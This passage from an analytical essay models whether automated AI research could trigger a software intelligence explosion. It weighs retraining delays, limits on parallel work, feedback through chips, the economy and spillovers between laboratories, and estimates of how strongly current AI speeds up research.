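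Some improvements also avoid the delay. A developer can give a finished model better prompts or tools, or make it cheaper to run, without training a new one. The delay rules out blow-up only if these immediate gains could not cause blow-up on their own.

### Shorter training runs

Eth and Davidson expect training runs to shorten as algorithms become more efficient. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much retraining would slow the acceleration. When training efficiency doubles, a developer can train a more capable model in the same time or an equally capable one in half the time. To double the overall pace of progress, the developer has to double the pace of software research and also use one doubling of efficiency to halve training time.

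Forethought's median assumption is that software has to double five times before the pace of research doubles, and retraining raises this to six. If the growth rate doubles every n doublings of software, it is proportional to S^(1/n), so the feedback order is 1 + 1/n. Retraining therefore lowers the order from 1.2 to about 1.17. For software that triples every year, this delays the blow-up from 4.5 years away to 5.5. The effect is larger when feedback is stronger. If a single doubling of software would double the pace, retraining lowers the order from 2 to 1.5 and doubles the time to blow-up, though progress still accelerates in both cases.

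A developer would have good reason to shorten its training runs if software progress sped up. Software has recently become three times as efficient each year. If that progress were eight times as fast, software would become nine times as efficient during a three-month run, and the developer could then train the same model in ten days.

The five-to-six estimate assumes that training runs have already become shorter as progress sped up. Forethought also simulates a sudden start, in which AI takes over research while training runs are still long and software already improves about ten times as fast as today. The table gives the months until the software level becomes infinite in this simulation.

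| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | – | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the explosion take two to three and a half times as long. Software still reaches infinity because there is no minimum delay. The simulated developer trains its AI continuously and can apply each better algorithm to the training already under way.

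Davidson and Houlden also added retraining to Forethought's larger simulation. The chance of three years' worth of progress in one year rose from 56% to 57%, and the chance of ten years' worth rose from 17% to 19%. Retraining doesn't always reduce progress in this version, because developers can allow longer training runs when progress slows, which makes the slowdown more gradual.

These estimates assume that a training run that needs half the compute takes half the time. But a training run is a long sequence of updates, each starting from the result of the last, so a better algorithm shortens the run only if it needs fewer updates or makes each one quicker. Forethought acknowledges that retraining could slow an explosion much more if developers cannot spread the work over enough chips at once. Developers could instead keep improving the same model after its main training, but GovAI finds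 it unclear how far this could go. GovAI also says there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes would hold back progress.

### Burtsev's reproduction number

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, combines delay with the growing difficulty of research. The model has a reproduction number, which I will not need elsewhere in symbols but which works like the one for an epidemic:

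reproduction number = feedback gain / β.

The feedback gain is the percentage by which research speeds up, after the delay, when the software level rises by 1%. It includes only benefits that remain after testing, integration and deployment. If that 1% rise could speed up research by 1% but slow human review halves the benefit, the gain is 0.5. With full automation and no shortage of compute, the gain equals λ, so the reproduction number equals r.

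If the number is above 1, a small extra improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle, and if it is below 1, the effect fades from cycle to cycle. More staff or chips can speed up progress without changing the number, so rapid progress alone does not show that improvements are amplifying themselves.

However fast research becomes, the extra improvement cannot grow at a rate above

ln(reproduction number)/τ.

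With a reproduction number of 2 and a delay of six months, the maximum growth rate is ln 2/0.5, or about 1.39 a year. An extra 1% of software efficiency today can grow to at most 2% after six months, 4% after a year and 16% after two years. The table shows how long the extra improvement takes to double at different research speeds, assuming β is 0.5.

| Yearly growth rate of software | No delay | Six-month delay |
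|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (tripling every year) | 15 months | 23 months |
| 11 | 1.5 months | 8 months |
| 110 | 5 days | 6.2 months |

The delay makes a modest difference at the recent pace, but at a hundred times that pace it almost completely determines the result, and only a shorter cycle would help.

The limit applies to how quickly the growth rate can rise, so software can still grow double-exponentially. In the earlier example with p = 2, the reproduction number is also 2, and the logarithm of x eventually almost doubles with each delay. Burtsev chose six months as a plausible delay. Nobody has directly measured the model's feedback gain or how quickly research gets harder in it.

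### Limits on parallel work

An AI laboratory could run far more researchers than it can usefully employ at once. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, put them into practice and test them, probably several times over.

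The fixed duplication exponent λ allows this kind of speed-up. With λ at 0.6, a million times as many researchers make progress about 4,000 times as fast, and adding more always helps. Trammell instead proposes that useful research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for dividing, coordinating and combining their work. If that technology can handle only a thousand times the original workforce, a million times as many researchers make progress only about 63 times as fast with the same λ, and adding more doesn't speed it up further.

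Part of the limit on parallel work comes from steps that have to happen in order. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but each experiment still takes time. The rest comes from coordination, since a million AI researchers need different plans and have to learn from each other's results. AI researchers can share code and experiment logs instantly, so Trammell expects a large one-time jump in how many can work together. He argues that the limit would still be finite, and that raising it is a research problem too.

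What happens next depends on how fast the limit rises. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

- If it rises at least as fast as research effort, the usual threshold for an explosion still applies.
- If it rises more slowly than research effort but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion still happens, but later.
- If it rises only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without causing endless acceleration.

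A limit on parallel work can lower the feedback order. Suppose the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to S, but the number who can usefully work together grows as S^v. Once the limit binds, the order is 1 + λv − β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the order is 1.1 when v is 1, the same as without a limit. It falls to 1.04 when v is 0.9 and to 1 when v is about 0.83. For software that initially triples every year, lowering v from 1 to 0.9 delays blow-up from about 9 years to 23. If v is below about 0.83, the growth rate falls over time.

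Past estimates of r cannot show which case applies. Trammell thinks coordination technology has usually kept up with the number of researchers, so there is little historical data on what happens when the technology falls behind. In this model, an explosion would still require an r of at least 1, but even an r above 1 would no longer be enough to predict one.

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem and the same amount of time. They might, for example, try to make the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficient. If λ is 0.6 at every group size, ten times as many agents should progress about four times as fast. If parallel work has a limit, the gains from adding agents should disappear beyond some group size, and repeating the test with better coordination tools would show whether that size can rise. Comparing groups over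 the same period helps to separate the limits of parallel work from the growing difficulty of research. But small models train in minutes, so researchers would learn more about coordination than about the months-long training runs of leading companies.

Even if adding more researchers has limited benefits, better researchers could still speed up progress. Trammell points out that each AI could develop better research judgement, and that future AI teams could be more intellectually diverse than human teams. Copies of a model today share the same biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr.

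### Amplification below a ceiling

Burtsev also considers a limit on how far software can improve. As software approaches this limit, research becomes harder without bound. If the feedback gain stays finite, the reproduction number must fall towards zero, so amplification ends before software reaches the limit.

AI can advance a great deal before it nears a limit. In Burtsev's illustrative scenarios, broadly capable AI (AGI) arrives halfway to the limit and much more capable AI (ASI) arrives 80% of the way there. Without feedback, these milestones take 24 and 96 years. The potential feedback gain varies between scenarios, and the share of it that reaches later research rises from half towards all.

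| Potential gain | Highest reproduction number | Amplification ends at | Years to AGI | Years to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 24 | 96 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | – | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 30% of the way | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 67% | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 87% | 4.5 | 4.95 |

With a gain of 0.5, improvements never amplify themselves, but ASI still arrives 22 years earlier. With a gain of 15, the wait between the milestones shrinks from 72 years to less than six months, although the limit is the same. Burtsev chose the gains and milestones to show different kinds of behaviour, so the years are not forecasts.

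Burtsev treats the limit as specific to one research paradigm, so a new architecture or training method could raise it and start another period of amplification. A series of such breakthroughs would produce several bursts of progress instead of a single S-shaped curve.

### The distance to the limits of software

Davidson and Houlden estimate how far software can still improve in their simulation by first comparing AI training with human learning. They assume that training the first fully automated AI researcher takes 10²⁸ operations, while a human brain performs about 10²⁴ during a lifetime of learning. This suggests that training could become 10,000 times more efficient just by matching people, and they widen that estimate to a range of 100 to one million times.

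They then list ways in which AI could learn more efficiently than people.

| Source of improvement | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Much more data relative to the size of the brain | 10–100,000 |
| More of the data relevant to the job | 3–10 |
| Better-quality data | 3–300 |
| Fewer physical constraints than the brain has | 3–100 |
| Combining the strengths of different human brains | 3–10 |
| Fundamentally better learning algorithms | 3–30 |
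| Better coordination between AI systems | 3–10 |

Multiplying these together gives a gain of roughly 10⁴ to 10¹⁴. Davidson and Houlden lower the top of the range to 10¹⁰, partly because some of the gains may overlap. Adding the distance to human learning gives their final range of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

The first row accounts for much of the uncertainty. The brain has around 10¹⁴ connections but, by Davidson and Houlden's count, takes in only about 10⁹ pieces of data in 30 years. Under a rule for language models of about 20 pieces of text per parameter, that is far too little data. But Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the brain may follow a different rule. Even their lowest estimate, a millionfold gain, is far larger than the disputed 22,000-fold improvement in language models between 2012 and 2023.

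How long progress accelerates depends on the starting value of α·r as well as the distance to the limit. In the simulation, α·r falls by the same amount each time software doubles and reaches zero at the limit. The table shows how much software improves before α·r drops below 1 and acceleration stops.

| Starting value of α·r | Limit of 10⁶ | Limit of 10¹¹ | Limit of 10¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 10-fold | 70-fold | 460-fold |
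| 2.4 | 3,200-fold | 2.6 million-fold | 2 billion-fold |

Doubling the starting value from 1.2 to 2.4 has a larger effect than raising the limit from 10⁶ to 10¹⁶. The steady decline is an assumption. Davidson and Houlden say returns could fall much earlier, or stay high until software is within a factor of ten of the limit.

Data could slow progress without setting a final ceiling. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that companies now rely largely on human expertise to improve their data. Once AI surpasses the best humans, it will have to produce better examples itself. New techniques will also lack the millions of human-written explanations and programs that help AI use existing ones. If these problems make every step take 50% longer, each step can still be shorter than the last, and a blow-up that would have taken 4.5 years takes 6.8.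 But if the problems get worse with each step, they also lower the feedback order and could stop the acceleration.

### Power and bandwidth

A data centre's electricity, cooling and bandwidth limit how much information it can process. Jafari and colleagues express this as

dx/dt ≤ b·f(x),

where b is the highest processing rate the data centre can sustain and f(x) is how much improvement the AI gets from each unit of processing. The tightest constraint determines b. For example, if a cooling system removes four watts of heat for each watt of electricity it uses, at most 80% of the power can go to the computers. Slow memory or network connections may lower b further.

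Erasing a bit of information also takes a minimum amount of energy, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. This limit is far off. At that minimum, one gigawatt could erase about 3 × 10²⁹ bits a second, while a training run of 10²⁶ operations over 100 days performs only about 10¹⁹ operations a second.

Growth can still blow up when b is fixed, because a more capable AI may use the same processing better. Jafari and colleagues' proof that blow-up is impossible therefore also requires f to rise slowly enough to keep growth finite under Osgood's test. A software intelligence explosion starts with fixed compute, so k already includes a limit on power, but power matters more if better AI needs more compute to run.

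Burtsev illustrates this second possibility by assuming that ASI needs 100 times as much compute as AGI and that available compute grows at a rate of 25% a year. If developers have eight times the compute they need when they reach AGI, enough for ASI will be available ten years later. If they have only twice what they need, it will take almost 16 years. In the scenario with a gain of 3, software takes 12 years to get from AGI to ASI, so only the smaller reserve causes a delay.

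### Growth spurts

AI may become very good at improving one part of its software long before it can improve the rest. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause growth spurts. They consider two processes that both use compute, so that overall efficiency is

1/S = 1/S₁ + 1/S₂.

Suppose AI can improve only S₂ while S₁ stays fixed. The table shows the overall software level for two starting points.

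| Improvement in S₂ | S₂ initially uses 50% of compute | S₂ initially uses 90% of compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 10-fold | 1.8 | 5.3 |
| 100-fold | 1.98 | 9.2 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 10 |

As the second process becomes more efficient, the first uses a growing share of the compute. If the two start with equal shares and S₂ improves a hundredfold, the second process uses only 1% of the compute, so another 1% improvement in S₂ raises overall efficiency by 0.01%.

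Acceleration ends much earlier than growth. If AI labour is proportional to S and does all the work on S₂, overall progress accelerates only while the second process uses more than (1 + β)/(1 + λ) of the compute. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, this threshold is 94%. These values give an r of 1.2, which would be enough for an explosion if AI could improve everything. But if AI can improve only a process that initially uses 99% of the compute, acceleration stops once software has improved about sixfold, although it can eventually improve a hundredfold.

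Some components also have low ceilings. If code already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency, its efficiency can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making finished models run faster, and less with new architectures, which take many resources to test. Progress can speed up again when AI learns to improve the component that has become the bottleneck.

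### Progress before each limit binds

Software efficiency has recently tripled each year. If automation made it improve eight times as fast and that pace held, it would double every 29 days. But if AI could improve only a component that uses half of the compute, the total gain would stay below twofold, so progress would stall before the first doubling was complete. If the component used 90% of the compute, the total gain would stay below tenfold, a level that software would otherwise reach in about three months. A training run today also takes roughly three months, so a developer that could not shorten its runs would be delayed almost from the start.

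Software's own limits are further away. At the same pace, software would reach Davidson and Houlden's lowest estimate of its limit after 19 months and their middle estimate, 10¹¹, after almost three years.

The limit on parallel work could take effect before any of these, even before software has improved. If a laboratory cannot coordinate the millions of AI researchers its compute could support, the initial speed-up may be well below eightfold.

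## Feedback through chips, the economy and other laboratories

A developer's AI can help engineers design better chips, earn money to buy more of them, and make discoveries that other laboratories build on. Together, these feedback routes can cause an explosion in AI research even if each is too weak to cause one alone.

### Two technologies that speed each other up

Suppose that one fixed team of people works on software and another works on chips. Better chips let the software team run more experiments, and better software helps the chip team with its designs. Let S be the software level and H the quality of chips, meaning how much computation a chip of a given cost performs. Then

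dS/dt = a·S^(1−β₁)·H^φ₁

dH/dt = b·H^(1−β₂)·S^φ₂

where β₁ and β₂ are the idea difficulties in the two fields and a and b are constants. The spillover φ₁ is the percentage by which software research speeds up when chips get 1% better. The spillover φ₂ is the percentage by which chip research speeds up when software gets 1% better.

Suppose both idea difficulties are 0.5, φ₁ is 0.9 and φ₂ is 0.4. Either technology alone has a feedback order of 0.5, so its growth slows, but together their growth accelerates. A 1% improvement in software speeds up chip research by 0.4%, so chips can get 0.8% better before the growing difficulty of chip research cancels the speed-up. Those chips speed up software research by 0.72%, which supports a further 1.44% improvement in software, more than the initial 1%.

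In general, each lap multiplies an improvement by φ₁φ₂/(β₁β₂), so growth blows up if φ₁φ₂ is greater than β₁β₂. Because only the products matter, a strong spillover in one direction can make up for a weak one in the other. But if φ₂ fell to 0.25, φ₁φ₂ would be 0.225, below the β₁β₂ of 0.25, and both technologies would slow down. In a hypercycle, by contrast, any closed loop causes blow-up, because molecules get no harder to copy as they accumulate.

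With many technologies there are too many loops to follow one by one. Economists instead put the effects in a table and calculate its largest eigenvalue. For the example, the table is:

| | Software 1% better | Chips 1% better |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on dS/dt | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Effect on dH/dt | 0.4% | 0.5% |

If software rises by 1.5% and chip quality by 1%, the speed of software improvement rises by 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.65%, and the speed of chip improvement by 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.1%. Both are 1.1 times the original increases. No other mix of increases keeps its proportions when multiplied by the table, and the factor of 1.1 is the table's largest eigenvalue. Because it is above 1, speeds rise by a larger percentage than levels do, so proportional growth rates go up. With a single technology, the table's only entry is the feedback order p, and the condition is the familiar p > 1.

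### Four sectors of an economy

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* applies this condition to software research, research on chip quality, general research and the production of output. General research makes the whole economy more productive, and output pays for more chips.

A simplified derivation adds up the feedback from each sector. The supply of AI labour is roughly the software level times chip quality times the number of chips, so a 1% rise in any of these raises AI labour by 1%. If AI labour grows by 1% and AI does a share f_S of software research, software research effort grows by about f_S per cent. The software level can then rise by r times as much before ideas become too hard to find. Chip research adds a similar term with its own r. Automated production and general research both raise output, which pays for more chips. If these gains add up to more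 than the original 1%, growth is explosive.

With the paper's calibration, the condition is

f_Y + f_S + 5f_H + 0.53f_A > 1

where the four shares are the automated parts of output, software research, chip research and general research. The weights on software and chips match the returns of about 1 and 5 discussed earlier. The table gives the left-hand side for several patterns of automation.

| What AI has automated | Left-hand side |
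|---|---|
| 13.3% of every sector | 1.00 |
| 20% of chip research only | 1.00 |
| All software research only | 1.00 |
| All general research only | 0.53 |
| Half of software research, 5% of the other sectors | 0.83 |
| All software research, 5% of the other sectors | 1.33 |

Software research alone barely reaches the threshold even when AI does all of it, so a little automation elsewhere can determine whether progress explodes. In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, the combination in the last row produces a singularity in about six years.

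Those six years depend on the assumed shares, and the model doesn't predict when AI will reach them. The result also depends heavily on chips. Automating 5% of chip research contributes 0.25 of the 0.33 by which the last row exceeds the threshold of 1. If the weight on chips were 3 instead of 5, the automation needed to reach the threshold would rise from 20% to 33% if only chip research were automated, and from 13% to 18% if every area were automated equally. The last row would still come to 1.23. Lower returns to software would matter more. With 5% automation elsewhere, full automation of software research is enough only if software's weight is above about 0.67, and some published ranges for r extend below that.

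The condition is also linear in the automated shares, which makes sense if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 1, but not if the remaining human tasks are weak links.

### A threshold without a date

Even if we know the threshold has been crossed, we know little about when an explosion would happen. In the example with two technologies, the condition does not depend on the constants a and b, but halving both would double the time to blow-up.

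The time to blow-up also depends on the starting growth rates. If software initially triples every year and chip quality doubles, blow-up comes after about 12 years. If chip quality initially rises by only 40% a year, blow-up takes about 18 years, and software's yearly gain falls from threefold to about 2.4-fold over the first 2.3 years before it begins to rise. An observer during those years would probably conclude that progress was leveling off, although the largest eigenvalue is 1.1 the whole time.

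### Three loops at different speeds

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) assesses how likely each loop is to accelerate once AI has fully automated the work in it. Chip technology here means the research and design done by companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, and chip production means building more chips with AI and robots.

| Loop | Estimate of r | Chance it accelerates alone | Chance together with the loops above it |
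|---|---|---|---|
| Software | around 1 | 50% | – |
| Chip technology | about 4 | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | above 1 | 80% | 90% |

For chip technology, the estimate of r starts from the historical value of about 5. Forethought assumes that 60% of the research is human thinking, and counting only that part reduces r to 3. Better chips also allow more capable models, which might double r to 6, but it falls to perhaps 4 as easy ideas run out. For chip production, the argument is that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories. That gives an r of 1, and any improvement in the robots raises it.

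The values of r add up when loops work together, so the combined chances are higher than the separate ones. If the loops were independent, the chance that at least one of the first two accelerates would be 82.5%, and with all three it would be 96.5%. Forethought's figures are lower because the loops share weaknesses. For example, if extra intelligence does little for research, all the loops are weaker.

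These judgments are in some tension with the four-sector model. If the historical return of 5 still held, full automation of chip research would exceed the threshold fivefold, yet Forethought gives it only a 65% chance of being enough. The difference presumably reflects doubts that past returns will last, since experts warn that current chip technology is approaching fundamental limits. Forethought's analysis, which it calls a rough research note, leaves out regulation and other human obstacles, so the chances of acceleration in practice are lower.

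The feedback loops most likely to accelerate also take the longest to complete. A developer can install a better algorithm within days, but a new chip design must be manufactured, and a new chip factory usually takes years to build and equip. Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loops out of most of their calibration partly because of these delays.

Burtsev's limit on delayed feedback illustrates the difference. If the software loop has a reproduction number of 1.2 and a delay of three months, an extra improvement can double in about a year. If the chip-factory loop has a reproduction number of 3 but a delay of three years, the same improvement can grow by at most 44% in a year. The factory loop amplifies an improvement far more per cycle, but the software loop completes twelve cycles in the three years the factory loop takes to complete one. If software progress stalls, however,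 the factory loop may revive it several years later.

### Growth in the stock of chips

AI computing capacity is growing fast, but the available figures don't show it accelerating. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. The signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

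The supply of AI labour has grown faster than computing power. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the amount of work AI agents could do on the world's chips grew 4.6-fold. Computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over the same year, so each unit of computing power could support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

This growth is weak evidence about the chip loops, because people still do most of the work of designing and building chips. A falling growth rate doesn't show how strong an automated loop would be, and a rising one wouldn't have either.

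Growing compute still changes what a weak software loop can do. Suppose that AI does all software research and that AI labour is proportional to both the software level and the stock of chips. Software grows r times as fast as research effort in the long run, so

g_S = r·(g_S + g_C), or g_S = g_C·r/(1 − r)

for r below 1, where g_C is the growth rate of the stock of chips. With chips growing 2.5-fold a year and an r of 0.5, software also settles at 2.5-fold a year. With an r of 0.8, it approaches 39-fold a year.

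Neither value of r would produce an explosion on fixed chips. In the second case, software would take years to approach its final pace. If β is 0.5 and software starts out improving threefold a year, the yearly gain reaches about 14-fold after five years. Software would slow down again if chips stopped growing, so this acceleration isn't self-sustaining. But someone watching only the software might mistake it for the start of a software intelligence explosion.

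### Paying for the chips

The money for new chips can come from the whole economy or from the revenue of one AI company. Cunningham and colleagues use the same equations for both.

Take a made-up company whose model capability is proportional to software and to training compute. A 1% rise in capability speeds up software research by 0.3% directly, and 1% more experimental and inference compute speeds it up by another 0.3%. With β at 0.5, the software loop contributes 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Suppose also that a 1% rise in capability increases revenue by y per cent, and that the company's compute grows in line with its revenue. More training compute adds y to the total, and more research compute adds 0.3·y/0.5 = 0.6y. Progress accelerates if

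0.6 + 1.6y > 1

which means that y has to be above 0.25. In this example, the software loop needs only modest help from revenue.

A single company may well achieve this. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a growing company can buy more chips without raising their price much, so this loop doesn't require AI to transform the economy.

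Expanding is harder for the whole industry than for one company. A company can gain revenue by taking customers from a rival, but the rival then has less money for chips. If every company tries to expand at once, they bid up the price of the same limited supply. The share of GDP invested in AI also cannot keep rising indefinitely. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7%. If this investment tripled every year while GDP grew by 5%, it would take up 4% of GDP after one year, 11% after two and 33% after three. Well before the third year, its growth would have to slow towards that of the economy, unless AI had greatly raised the economy's growth rate.

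Large technology companies are already near the limits of what they can pay for out of current income. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They can borrow or raise money from investors, and Epoch AI concluded in an August case study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute. But lenders and investors eventually want returns, so continued financing still depends on how much AI adds to output.

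Measured growth so far provides little evidence about that. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that AI spending added about 0.73 percentage points to US growth in the first quarter, when the economy grew at an annual rate of 2.1%. This contribution comes from purchases of software, computers, data centres and power equipment, and would appear in GDP even if the finished data centres stood idle. For the economic loop to work, AI must then make production more efficient, and part of the extra output must pay for more chips.

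### Memory, energy and land

More money doesn't immediately produce more chips if one component is scarce. The Federal Reserve (2026) describes high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips quickly, as an increasingly binding constraint. Two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make most of it. In the short run, extra demand for a scarce component mainly raises its price, so doubling spending buys less than twice as much compute.

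The largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years. Since mid-2024, the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months. The record for computing capacity has grown faster, doubling every seven months, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

AI's power use cannot keep growing at that pace for long. AI already uses tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York State. If its consumption doubled every ten months, it would grow a thousandfold in a little over eight years, to tens of terawatts. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of energy in all forms. More efficient chips would allow computing capacity to grow after power use levelled off, but then the chip-technology loop would have to supply all the growth.

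Economists similarly treat land and natural resources as factors that people cannot produce more of. If such fixed factors account for 10% of production costs and AI and robots do all the work, doubling the machines raises output only 1.87-fold, and the weight on f_Y in the four-sector condition falls from 1 to 0.9. Better technology can make up the missing 0.1. In the calibration, fully automated general research contributes 0.53, so a fixed factor of this size would not prevent an explosion.

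This calculation assumes that the fixed factors keep their 10% share of costs. If machines are a poor substitute for land or energy, that share rises as machines multiply, and economic growth keeps slowing. Forethought replies that innovation has historically more than made up for scarce raw materials. That is good evidence about gradual growth over centuries, but in an explosion the substitutes would have to arrive within years, and some would need new mines or power stations.

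### Laboratories that learn from each other

Laboratories can also form a feedback loop. They read each other's papers, hire each other's staff and use the same software, so an improvement at one can speed up research at another. Burtsev puts these effects in a table like the one for software and chips. Each entry is the improvement that a 1% gain at one laboratory eventually causes at that laboratory or another, after allowing for idea difficulty. Research as a whole is self-amplifying if the table's largest eigenvalue is above 1.

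For example, suppose three laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7, so the effects of an extra improvement would fade at any of them alone. Suppose each also gains 0.2% from every 1% improvement at either of the others. An extra 1% at all three then leads to 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.1% at each in the next cycle, so the group amplifies improvements even though no single laboratory would. If secrecy halved the spillovers, the total would fall to 0.9% and the effects would fade again.

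Burtsev compares three imagined research networks, with research effort measured relative to an earlier scenario.

| Network | Research effort | Delay | Years to AGI | Further years to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Open exchange | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Competing global blocs | 1.2 | 1 year | 9.0 | 4.5 |

The open network goes from AGI to ASI fastest and with the least effort, because discoveries circulate freely. The competing blocs reach AGI first, but ideas spread more slowly between them. These numbers are illustrative too, so they don't show whether openness or competition would bring ASI sooner.

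Nobody has measured the spillovers between AI laboratories, and they may be weaker than Burtsev's equations imply. In those equations, research at each laboratory gets harder only as that laboratory advances. But if laboratories are all looking for the same improvements, a discovery at one also leaves fewer for the others.

Estimates can also count spillovers twice. A laboratory's past software gains include methods it learned from others, so an r based on its own staff and progress already includes some of that benefit. Adding a separate term for other laboratories would overstate the feedback. For the same reason, a developer that automated its research in secret and got so far ahead that it could learn nothing more from its rivals might get lower returns than its history suggests.

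## How strong the feedback is in AI laboratories today

Better software makes AI more capable, and more capable AI speeds up software research. Benchmarks show fairly well how much capability improves with better software and more compute. Hardly anyone has measured how much research speeds up as AI becomes more capable, although the strength of this feedback loop depends on it.

A laboratory could measure the feedback directly by giving some teams its newest model and others the previous one, keeping staff and compute the same, and comparing how much each team improves the software. The difference would be the effect of one step in capability. Most published figures instead compare research with AI to research without it, which gives the combined effect of every step so far. If researchers work four times as fast with AI, last year's models may account for the whole speedup. In that case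 the newest improvements no longer feed back into research, even though progress is fast.

Growth can also accelerate for reasons other than feedback. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. The total grows faster as Anthropic's share of it rises, even if neither company's growth speeds up. Similarly, the acceleration Epoch AI found in three measures of capability seems to come from reasoning models, which were largely a human invention.

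### A threshold of 15% per point

Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong the response would have to be. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where 1% more training compute adds about 0.065 points. If better software has the same effect as more compute, software has to improve by about 15% to add one point.

With their r of 1, research effort has to grow as fast as software to keep the pace of progress constant. A 15% improvement in software thus makes the next percentage gain take 15% more research effort, but it also adds one point of capability. If that point raises research effort by more than 15%, progress accelerates. In symbols, with e for the proportional rise in research effort per point, the condition is

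r × 6.5 × e > 1.

For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues then estimate how much each added point has raised productivity in practice. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at the time did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. In a survey that Anthropic published in April 2026, its staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loop was too weak over this period for acceleration to sustain itself.

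They think the fourfold figure is probably too high, and a lower one would strengthen their conclusion. The figure also describes people's productivity, but research needs compute too. The table shows the gain per point for several speed-ups over the same 16 points. The last column assumes that labour accounts for half of research effort and that compute doesn't change.

| Speed-up from AI | If it applies to all research | If it applies only to labour |
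|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 4% | 2% |
| 4-fold | 9% | 4% |
| 10-fold | 15% | 7% |

The threshold is just as uncertain. It falls to about 9% if software improves sixfold a year instead of threefold, and to about 7% at Ho's best guess of tenfold, which gives an r of 2.1. A response of 9% would then be enough. The value of 6.5 is also uncertain. If part of past software progress depended on growing compute, as Gundlach and colleagues found, better software on fixed chips adds fewer points and the threshold rises.

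The calculation also mixes models, since the survey asked about Claude Mythos Preview but the 16-point increase is measured up to Opus 4.8. If Mythos Preview scores higher than Opus 4.8, the fourfold gain corresponds to more than 16 points, so each point contributed less to it.

An average over 16 points is also a poor guide to the latest ones. Suppose the first eight points raised productivity from 1 to 1.3 and the next eight raised it from 1.3 to 4. The average gain would still be 9% per point, but the gain over the last eight would be about 15% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the response is probably rising, because the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the one from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They therefore don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

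### Spending on AI researchers

A company's spending can also be used to estimate the response. If a company divides its budget well, the share it spends on running AI researchers equals the elasticity of research effort to AI labour. Multiplying that share by the extra AI labour that one point of capability is worth gives the estimate. Cunningham and colleagues put that extra labour at 15–30%, based on a 2023 study of how developers can trade training compute for inference compute.

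On these figures, a company that spends 20% of its research budget on AI researchers gains only 3–6% per point. To reach the 15% threshold, it would have to spend at least half of that budget on them, and possibly all of it.

OpenAI's hundredfold increase in six months shows how quickly the agents' share of compute can grow, but OpenAI did not publish the share itself. It must have started at 1% or less, since no share can exceed 100%. The figure also measures compute rather than results, so it would rise even if the agents wrote code that nobody needs.

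The method probably understates the current response. A company that multiplies its use of something by 100 in six months was presumably using too little of it before, and may still be. If so, an extra dollar spent on AI researchers achieves more than an extra dollar spent elsewhere, and the budget share is lower than the true elasticity. The 2023 study also predates coding agents, which may gain more from extra capability than the models it covered.

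### Code, surveys and automated tasks

Laboratories have published several other figures that people often take as measures of AI's contribution to research. Each counts something different.

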